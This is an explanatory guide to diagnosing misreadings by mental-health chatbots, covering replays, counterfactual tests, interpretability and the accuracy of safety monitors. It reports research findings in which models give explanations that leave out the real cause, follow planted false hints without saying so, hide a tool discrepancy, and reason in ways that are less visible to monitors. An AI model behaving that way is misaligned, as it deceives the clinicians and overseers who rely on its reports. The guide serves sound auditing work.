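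The log of component outputs shows that the classifier produced 0.41, but not why the score wasn't higher. It also can't show that a retrieved exercise affected the reply, because a language model may ignore material in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a simple calculation with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A counseling chatbot could likewise receive a grounding exercise from the library and suggest slow breathing instead.

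### Replay and its limits

If a replay produces the faulty advice again, the reviewer knows that the fault can recur. If the new reply is fine, the reviewer has learned very little, because replies vary even on identical input.

One cause is random word choice, which a developer can control with a fixed seed or with a temperature of 0, at which the model always takes the most probable next fragment. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice. The probabilities can also vary slightly from run to run.

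This happens because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says hosted models give inconsistent output mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. A client's reply may therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the server at the time.

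Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Morph. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers not to treat temperature 0 as a guarantee of identical outputs, and tells them to archive the raw outputs.

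Small numerical differences matter most when the model gives two words almost the same probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across different processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a reply begins "It sounds as if you feel", and the model gives "tired" a probability of 0.47 and "hopeless" 0.46. A tiny shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply will follow from whichever word ranks higher. Ambiguous messages may well produce many near ties, which would make the misreadings that most interest a therapist the hardest to reproduce.

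Exact replay is possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab modified the software so that 1,000 runs of a small open model gave identical output. The first version cut the number of requests the server could handle by about 61.5 percent. Another project, LLM-42, reduces this slowdown by enforcing identical output only for the requests that need it. A counseling service would have to include its live conversations among those requests, because turning the feature on only for the review gives a repeatable reply that may differ from the one the client received.

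The model may also have changed since the conversation. Providers can replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with each reply to help developers notice such changes. If the code in the log differs from the code in the replay, the reviewer is no longer testing the same system.

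Sometimes the reviewer can't query the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts. A clinic that receives a complaint after the vendor has retired a model would be in the same position, so its contract should specify how long the vendor will keep each version available for review.

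Even with the right model, one replay is weak evidence. If 70 percent of replies are faulty, a single replay will still look fine 30 percent of the time. If 10 percent are faulty, five replays will all look fine 59 percent of the time. A developer who repairs a fault and then gets 20 good replies in 20 replays can't rule out a remaining fault rate of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

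Replays also work best one turn at a time. Once a replay produces a different reply, the rest of the logged conversation no longer fits, because the client was answering the original reply. Continuing the conversation requires a simulated client, and the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test is a replay with one element changed. To test the memory item about the lost job, the reviewer first defines the fault, for instance "the reply attributes the silence to the lost job". The vendor then runs the logged prompt 20 times as it was and 20 times without the memory item. All the numbers here are invented:

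| Prompt | Replays | Faulty replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Without "lost job in spring" | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |

The difference is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Because 20 replays are a small sample, the reviewer also needs a margin of error:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) = √0.015 ≈ 0.122

95% interval ≈ 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.122 = 0.36 to 0.84

This formula is rough when a count is as low as 2. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives 0.30 to 0.77. Both intervals are well above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. With this prompt and this model version, the memory item made the faulty advice much more frequent.

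The test can only estimate how likely it is that the item caused the particular reply the client read. If the item never prevents the fault, about 12 of every 14 faulty replies depend on it, and the other two would have occurred without it. The two faulty replies without the item also show that something else can produce the same advice. The developer still has to work out what to repair, because the stored fact may be correct and useful in other conversations. In that case, the instructions for using it need to change.

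The reviewer should also replace the item with a neutral one of similar length, such as "has two cats", because removing text shortens the prompt, and that alone could affect the reply. If the fault rate stays at 0.70 after the replacement, the job wasn't the problem, and the model may be handling any stored fact badly.

If the client also mentioned the lost job during the session, removing only the memory item may not change the chatbot's answer. The reviewer would then have to test four prompts: with both mentions, with each one alone, and with neither. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty in *Walk the Talk?*, where their automated version of such tests sometimes failed for closely related facts.

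A therapist who already suspects the memory item may be stricter with replies generated with it in the prompt. Someone else should therefore shuffle the 40 replies and hide which prompt produced each one. A reviewer who tests 20 harmless elements one at a time at the 95 percent level should expect about one to look influential by chance, so any surprising result needs a second set of replays.

Memory is a sensible element to test early. Fang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a large scale by adding user profiles to the models' memory. They measured accuracy and also counted how many answers changed. This "flip rate" can tell a reviewer more than accuracy, because a memory item can correct some answers and spoil others while leaving overall accuracy the same.

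A vendor with access to the model's probabilities can run a more sensitive test without generating new replies. The vendor feeds the model the logged reply and calculates how probable each word was with and without the memory item. In a hypothetical case, the word "job" might have a probability of 0.62 with the item and 0.04 without it. The test directly measures the item's effect on the words the client read, but it can miss an influence on the general direction of the reply if the model would have expressed the same misreading in other words.

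### The model's own account

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. If the log includes this reasoning, a reviewer will naturally read it first. It may contain a sentence such as "the user lost their job, so they may feel excluded", but that sentence is a faithful explanation only if it helped produce the reply. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), asking a model to explain itself can't ensure a faithful explanation, because the model writes the explanation in the same way as any other text.

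Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now several generations old, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time and cited skills, traits and age to explain its choice. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

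The researchers turned this idea into a measurement. For each fact in a question, they estimated two quantities:

- The effect is how much the model's answers change when the fact changes or disappears. Matton and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.
- The stated importance is the share of the model's explanations that present the fact as a reason.

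Faithfulness is the correlation between how often the model cites a fact and how much that fact affects its answer, so it runs from −1 to 1. A faithful model often cites the facts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

One of their 30 medical questions concerned a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused further treatment. The models had to choose a long-term treatment from cognitive behavioral therapy, inpatient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants. The researchers collected 50 replies to each version of the question. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

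| Fact in the case | Effect on the answer | Stated importance |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The fact with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. A clinician who read them would have concluded that the vital signs and the refusal mattered most, and would have found that reasonable. Across all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

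A newer study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), used different tests on stronger models. The researchers gave 100 multiple-choice medical questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on for each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer.

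That figure sounds worse than it is. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing a single step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text makes redundant. If a question mentions both a fever and a high temperature, either one can be removed and the model can still answer correctly. But the 10 percent could also be too high, because the measure compares only two answers, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

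In their other main test, which is harder to dismiss, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to the question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", when B was wrong. GPT-5 chose the suggested answer 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations for these answers, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did and gave medical reasons instead. The researchers searched for acknowledgments with an automatic text filter, which may have missed subtle ones. Models that learn to follow instructions could also be expected to follow an explicit hint. But a counseling prompt contains a lot of material that can act as a hint, including stored facts and the client's theories about what other people think. If one of these determines the reply, the chatbot may leave it out of its reasoning and give a psychological explanation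 instead.

Readers can't reliably detect this from the text. In the same study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For GPT-5, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand.

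The word "faithfulness" can also mislead a clinic comparing products. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) evaluates explanations by how well they match clinical reasoning about specific phrases and symptoms. A model can score well by naming the phrases a psychologist would name, even if those phrases didn't influence its output. A vendor that advertises faithful explanations should be able to show that changing the stated reason changes the reply.

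Written reasoning is still worth reading. If it dwells on an irrelevant stored fact, as it often did in Fang and colleagues' study, that fact is a good candidate for a counterfactual test. A fact's absence from the reasoning is much weaker evidence that it had no influence, and may become weaker still. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

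Explanations requested afterwards are even weaker evidence. When a therapist asks the chatbot the next morning why it brought up the lost job, the model generates new text, mainly from the transcript. The memory item may no longer be in the prompt, and a different model version may be answering. The question can also suggest its own answer. "Did you say that because of the job loss?" works much like Afolabi and colleagues' hint, so the therapist learns little if the chatbot agrees.

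*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that models' statements about what would have changed their replies are also unreliable. A reviewer can still learn from such a statement by testing it, even if it turns out to be false. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which someone changes the supposedly decisive factor in the input and checks whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. If the chatbot's explanation is that the client's words "stopped talking" led to its reply, the vendor can reword that phrase and run 20 replays.

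### Scores for individual words

Some tools color the words in a message by how much each one contributed to a result. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for estimating these contributions. LIME removes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the pattern. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds across every order in which they could be added.

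Suppose the risk classifier gives the following scores, again invented, when parts of the client's message are missing:

| Phrases present | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Only "stopped talking" | 0.15 |
| Only "I can't do this anymore" | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.41 |

"I can't do this anymore" adds 0.25 to the score when it comes first (0.35 − 0.10) and 0.26 when it comes second (0.41 − 0.15), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.255. "Stopped talking" adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.06 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.055. The two values add up to 0.31, the difference between the full score and the score with neither phrase.

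The reviewer now knows that the classifier responded to the more worrying phrase. But the values don't explain why the phrase added only 0.255 when another 0.09 would have triggered a flag. Perhaps many people in the training data wrote the same words about homework. Afolabi and colleagues object that both methods show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model had learned about them, and that this can give readers the impression of humanlike reasoning.

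Word scores suit a classifier because it produces one number. A 60-word reply has no such number, so the reviewer must first choose something to explain, such as the probability of the word "job". The number of word combinations also doubles with each additional word and exceeds a million at 20 words, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample. LIME adds a further uncertainty because it uses a simple formula in place of the real model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* warns that the resulting explanation may not be true of the original model.

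Deleting words can also leave a sentence that no client would write, such as "I do this anymore," which is ungrammatical rather than milder. For most reviews, a counterfactual test that changes a whole fact and keeps the language natural will be easier to interpret.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The methods described so far don't examine the language model's internal computation. Interpretability researchers study its activations, the unlabeled numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to translate activations into sentences.

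Their method uses two additional language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible:

error = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

A description that omits important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favors informative descriptions. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable, so the researchers had to check this separately.

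One of their cases resembles the misreadings in this field. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation involving suicide and self-harm, it replied in Russian. The descriptions contained references to Russian before the word "vodka", which seemed an obvious explanation, appeared in the message. They also contained the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language.

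In that investigation, the investigators got the idea from reading the model's internal activity, ruled out the simpler explanation with a counterfactual test, and found the cause in the training data. A clinic could have run the champagne test with the vendor's help, but it couldn't have found the cause, because that required both the model's internal numbers and its training data.

The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a specific source that one description named but the original text, about Korean historical records, didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than details such as names and quotations, and that a claim was more credible when it recurred over several neighboring words. A reviewer can check statements about the text against the transcript, but not statements about how the model interpreted the client.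 The reviewer should therefore test a description such as "user feels rejected by friends" further before including it in a report.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. The model was completing a rhyme, and a description indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the descriptions capture some of what affects the output, but not all of it.

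Unlike replay, this approach doesn't require the model to generate a new reply, so random word choice doesn't affect the review. The vendor can feed the logged prompt and reply through the same model and read its activity at each word. The vendor still needs the exact model version, and small rounding differences remain.

Anthropic has recently made such practical uses a priority. In the December update, Lindsey describes a shift away from trying to explain entire neural networks and toward safety work with results within 6 to 18 months. This work includes investigating the causes of unwanted behavior, which often means finding what in the context led the model to act as it did. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense. A year earlier,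 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from complete explanations in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

The other obstacle is that a clinic using a commercial model can't see the model's activations and depends on the vendor to examine them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with finished translators for several popular open models. A company that builds its chatbot on one of these models could investigate a misreading itself, though it would need a specialist.

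### Choosing a method

A reviewer can work down the following table and stop once there is enough evidence for the decision. One good counterfactual test may be enough to justify turning off a harmful memory item, but retraining a model requires more evidence.

| Method | Records needed | Question it answers | Typical error | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component outputs | Scores, thresholds, search results, drafts, filter actions | Which step outside the language model failed? | Assuming that a retrieved exercise influenced the reply | Clinic, with access to the log |
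| Replay | Complete prompt, configuration, exact model version | Can the fault recur, and how often? | Trusting a single run | Vendor, or clinic with a test system from the vendor |
| Counterfactual test | The same, with each memory item and passage stored separately | Does this element make the fault more frequent? | Missing a second source of the same fact | Vendor runs it; clinic chooses the element and rates the replies |
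| Written reasoning | Reasoning text saved with the reply | What may have influenced the reply? | Mistaking a plausible reason for the cause | Clinic, if the vendor releases the text |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Transcript and the exact question asked | Which explanation is worth testing? | Suggesting the answer in the question | Clinic |
| Word scores | Message and access to the classifier | Which words raised or lowered the score? | Reading a score as a reason | Usually the vendor |
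| Internal activity | Logged text, exact model and its activations | What did the model represent without writing it? | Believing invented details | Vendor, or a specialist if the model is open |

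## How are the conversations that need review found?

A reviewer can run these tests only on a conversation that somebody has already picked out. If a later check had not sent "I can't do this anymore" to the clinic's queue, that conversation would have stayed among thousands of others. Misreadings come to light in four main ways:

| Route | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Client's complaint | Replies that hurt or made no sense to the client | Bad advice the client liked, and clients who leave without complaining |
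| Therapist's observation | Replies that conflict with what the therapist knows about the client | Conversations the therapist never opens |
| Automatic flag | Faults that the developer defined in advance | Most other faults |
| Random sample | Faults nobody thought of | Rare faults |

Clients sometimes like a reply that clinicians consider a failure. In one Ash conversation that Stamatis and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot calmed a client who wanted to self-harm but offered no crisis resources. The clinicians counted this as a failure, but the client left positive feedback saying the urge had gone away. Other clients may simply stop using the chatbot. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites research in which women stopped seeking help after dismissive responses from their doctors.

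A therapist can notice mistakes that other people can't detect from the transcript. If a client has told only her therapist that breathing exercises make her panic worse, the chatbot's suggestion of slow breathing will look sensible to other reviewers. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot that Grow Therapy, a US company that connects clients with therapists, offers for use between sessions. Therapists can open their clients' conversations, which lets them notice such mistakes, and can switch the chatbot off. But the service had about 350,000 conversations in ten months, far too many for therapists to find every mistake by reading.

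### How a safety monitor works

A safety monitor is a separate program that reads conversations and flags those that may need human attention. During a conversation, Grow Therapy's system sends each client message to two language models at once, one that writes the reply and a monitor that checks for danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist. Another language model later scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and clinicians use the scores to decide which conversations to read first.

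Developers also have to decide how much evidence should trigger a flag. Stamatis and colleagues ran a language model four times on each conversation to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In their September 2025 sample of 10,000, one positive run sent a conversation to clinicians unless Ash's own classifier had already flagged it. The clinicians read 276 conversations and confirmed 45, or 16 percent. For the December sample, also of 10,000, the researchers required three positive runs out of four because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle. The clinicians read 68 conversations from this sample and confirmed 35, or 51 percent.

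A stricter rule can miss real cases. The researchers checked the 318 September conversations that had only one or two positive runs and found none in which an at-risk client had gone without crisis resources. The stricter rule therefore probably missed few cases of this kind.

### One message or the whole conversation

Some clients reveal distress a little at a time, so a monitor that scores each message separately may never flag the conversation. Peart and colleagues tested how chatbots handle this gradual disclosure. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five signs of trouble. The simulated user chatted about everyday tasks for 21 turns and either mentioned all five signs in the last message or scattered them through the conversation. The support workers decided what an adequate reply would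 be.

GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26 to 59 percent of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68 to 97 percent and 59 to 87 percent. Most of these chatbots failed to connect scattered signs even with the whole conversation available, and a monitor that receives one message at a time can't connect them.

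People also make the mistake of considering risk assessments separately. Peart and colleagues cite six domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

Clinicians also agree more about whole conversations than about single turns. When the psychologists who worked with Areias and colleagues judged whether there was risk, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. But a reviewer can't tell from a verdict on the whole conversation where it went wrong, so a useful monitor needs to score single turns as well.

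*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an auditing program that generates conversations and scores them for risk. One language model played a client with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission for a risky plan. It talked to a chatbot for up to ten turns and tried to provoke unsafe replies. Each of the 30 client profiles was run three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health risks and quoted the passages behind each score.

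The judge scored each turn using only the client's message and the reply to it. The average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so the two methods usually rank conversations similarly. But a turn score can't reflect how the client's earlier messages change the meaning of a later one.

The researchers used the turn scores to find the first reply that reached 7 for concerning behavior. When they replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in the original conversation. The effect is small, but it is a reason for reviewers to look for the first bad reply.

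A single flagged reply is weak evidence of harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that flags tend to recur on the next turn. It also reports that when a reply had one kind of flag, the other kinds appeared in it 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they did overall, depending on the first kind. A clinic could therefore review conversations with several flags before those with one.

### ASTRA's results on 100 transcripts

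In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) at Rush University Medical Center tested ASTRA, a monitor that evaluates only whole conversations. ASTRA gives GPT-5-chat a full transcript and definitions of eight behaviors, and the model returns a yes or no for each. The researchers had to loosen the hosting service's standard content filter so that the model could process passages about suicide and violence.

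Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations between a client and an AI therapist. About half were meant to have 15 to 30 turns and the rest 31 to 60. Half of the risky behaviors were meant to be subtle, such as a client calling life pointless, and half overt, such as describing a suicide plan. Two people labeled each transcript independently, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 49 of the 800 labels. The resulting consensus labels served as the standard.

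In the table, sensitivity is the share of real cases that ASTRA flagged, and specificity is the share of transcripts without the behavior that it left unflagged. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Behavior | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Client: thoughts of self-harm | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) | 1.00 (0.95–1.00) |
| Client: thoughts of harming others | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 0.98 (0.92–1.00) |
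| Client: flirting | 1.00 (0.79–1.00) | 0.98 (0.92–1.00) |
| Client: using the tool for something else | 0.85 (0.55–0.98) | 0.98 (0.92–1.00) |
| Chatbot: poor response to self-harm | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) | 1.00 (0.95–1.00) |
| Chatbot: poor response to thoughts of harming others | 0.93 (0.68–1.00) | 0.99 (0.94–1.00) |
| Chatbot: flirting | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 1.00 (0.96–1.00) |
| Chatbot: rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) |

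ASTRA flagged every client with thoughts of self-harm, including those who only hinted at them. But it missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded poorly (6 of 23, calculated from the published rates). Therapists most need to review these conversations, which may also be harder to recognize because the monitor has to detect what the chatbot's reply left out.

Of the 100 transcripts, 22 had at least one wrong label. Sixteen had a missed behavior and seven had a false alarm. In the four categories about self-harm and harm to others, nine transcripts had an error. Szoke and colleagues consider this a low burden because no transcript had more than two errors, but a clinic that relied on all eight labels would have had wrong information about roughly one conversation in five.

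Halfway through, the researchers extended the definitions to cover harm to minors. Sensitivity for rude or inappropriate remarks then dropped from 0.79 to 0.55. This may be chance, because there were few cases and the model can answer differently each time. The researchers suggest running such a monitor several times and taking the majority answer. They also state that the results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

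The people whose judgments served as the standard used the same definitions as ASTRA. The study therefore shows how well the model applies those definitions, but not whether the definitions cover the faults that matter to therapists.

### False alarms when faults are rare

The clinicians wrote many faults into the transcripts. Real conversations will probably contain far fewer, which changes the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the chatbot responds poorly to self-harm. With a sensitivity of 0.74, ASTRA would find 74 and miss 26.

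ASTRA raised no false alarms in this category. But only 77 transcripts lacked the fault, too few to rule out a specificity of 0.95, the lower confidence limit. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 9,900 conversations, which is 495:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to self-harm | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| No such fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 569 | 9,431 | 10,000 |

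Share of flags that are right = 74 / (74 + 495) ≈ 13%

If 23 percent of the conversations had the fault, as in the test, about 82 percent of flags would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity. A vendor that advertises how often its flags are right should therefore report how common the faults were in its test. The share of flags that are right depends just as much on specificity. If specificity were 0.995 rather than 0.95, the 10,000 conversations would produce about 50 false alarms, and 60 percent of flags would be right.

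Stamatis and colleagues measured these rates in real use. Clinicians who couldn't see the automatic results read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1 percent. The automated judge, under the rule of three positive runs out of four, flagged all six and five others, so 55 percent of its flags were right. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. The judge also looked for risk in what the client said, which ASTRA found easier than judging the chatbot's response.

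### How far clinicians agree on a fault

All these calculations assume that clinicians can agree on what counts as a fault. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked this for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Simulated clients with ten profiles held 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the client to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They rated each item as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

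The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating about 75 percent of the time. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of ratings was best practice and high potential for harm. This is partly because a different answer to a single item in the scoring guide can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

An automated judge, GPT-4o, reached an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. This score doesn't show that it was better than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some individual quirks. With the judge counted as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. The automated judges identified 77 to 85 percent of the ratings of high potential for harm, depending on the model. Agreement was higher when the client was in imminent danger or spoke openly. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health,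 the company behind VERA-MH, and trained together, so outside clinicians might agree less.

Agreement was much lower when 27 doctors rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were in single exchanges from SIM-VAIL. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, while a doctor's rating and the automated judge's correlated at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as another clinician's. That is a weak standard because the doctors agreed so little, but their disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match them. If the doctors' errors are independent, even a judge that perfectly matched their shared view would correlate with a single doctor at only about √0.41 = 0.64.

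Automated judges can also be biased toward replies from the same model. In SIM-VAIL, models gave their own replies lower risk scores than other judges did. A service should therefore use different models for counseling and monitoring.

A monitor's reported accuracy also depends on how researchers combine reviewers' differing opinions. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist considered it so. By that standard, 84 percent of their monitor's flags for harm to others were correct. When they required a majority, 55 percent of the same flags were correct.

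### Scoring the choice of technique

None of these tools directly checks whether an exercise suited the client. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The scale rates 11 skills of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) from 0 to 6, including pacing, homework, strategy for change and use of CBT techniques. Two licensed practitioners used it to rate 116 simulated conversations of ten messages each. Both practitioners rated about a fifth of the conversations, which let the researchers measure their agreement.

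Agreement between clinicians was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but 0.55 for the strategy for change and 0.35 for the use of techniques. It was lowest, at 0.23, for guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help clients reach their own conclusions. TherapyGym also uses the scores to train chatbots, but Huang and colleagues left guided discovery and the use of techniques out of the training because the ratings were too inconsistent. Clinicians agreed poorly on the skill that matters most for spotting an unsuitable exercise.

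The best automated judge's skill scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. The judge also looked for four types of safety fault, such as ignoring a crisis, and found 90 percent of the cases. But its combined accuracy score suggests that only about 40 percent of its safety flags were correct.

The researchers then applied the judge to 133 real sessions led by human clinicians, which other researchers had already labeled as high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13. The judge can apparently distinguish good sessions from bad ones, but this result doesn't show that it can find one unsuitable exercise in an otherwise good session. A low score for technique is a reason for a therapist to read the conversation, but it doesn't prove that there was a mistake.

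### Tests before release and monitoring in use

Many of these testing tools are never run on real clients' conversations, so a good result from one of them doesn't show that a vendor monitors its chatbot, though the vendor may present it that way. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is another example of a test before release, and it uses simulated teenagers.

| Tool | Purpose | Evidence so far |
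|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Test before release | 90 simulated conversations |
| SIM-VAIL | Test before release | 810 simulated conversations |
| SAFE-Teen | Test before release | 32,555 simulated conversations |
| TherapyGym | Test and training before release | 116 simulated conversations, 133 sessions with human therapists |
| ASTRA | Monitoring in use | 100 transcripts written by clinicians |
| Sword Health's safety layer | Monitoring in use | 662 simulated conversations |
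| Ash's classifier and automated judge | Monitoring in use | 20,000 real conversations |
| Grow Therapy's monitors | Monitoring in use | About 350,000 real conversations |

Tests before release can still reveal weaknesses that a monitor should cover. In SAFE-Teen, telling 18 chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first reduced the overall failure rate from 43 to 25 percent. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly in 52 percent of conversations with indirect signs of suicide risk, a weakness that a vendor would have hidden by reporting only the overall improvement.

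Simulated clients are also only partly realistic. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated clients' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5. The clients were supposed to differ in how openly they spoke about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 37 percent of the time. A test may therefore include fewer guarded clients than its designers planned.

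### Random samples of unflagged conversations

A clinic that reads only flagged conversations can count false alarms but not missed faults. To estimate how many faults it misses, it has to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 300 and find no faults. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so the true rate is probably below 1 percent. When a sample contains no faults, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

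With a limit of 1 percent, the 9,431 unflagged conversations in the ASTRA example could still contain nearly 100 faults. They contain 26, and a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 44 percent of the time. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a fault to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. These limits hold only if reviewers recognize every fault they read. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 conversations doubles to 2 percent.

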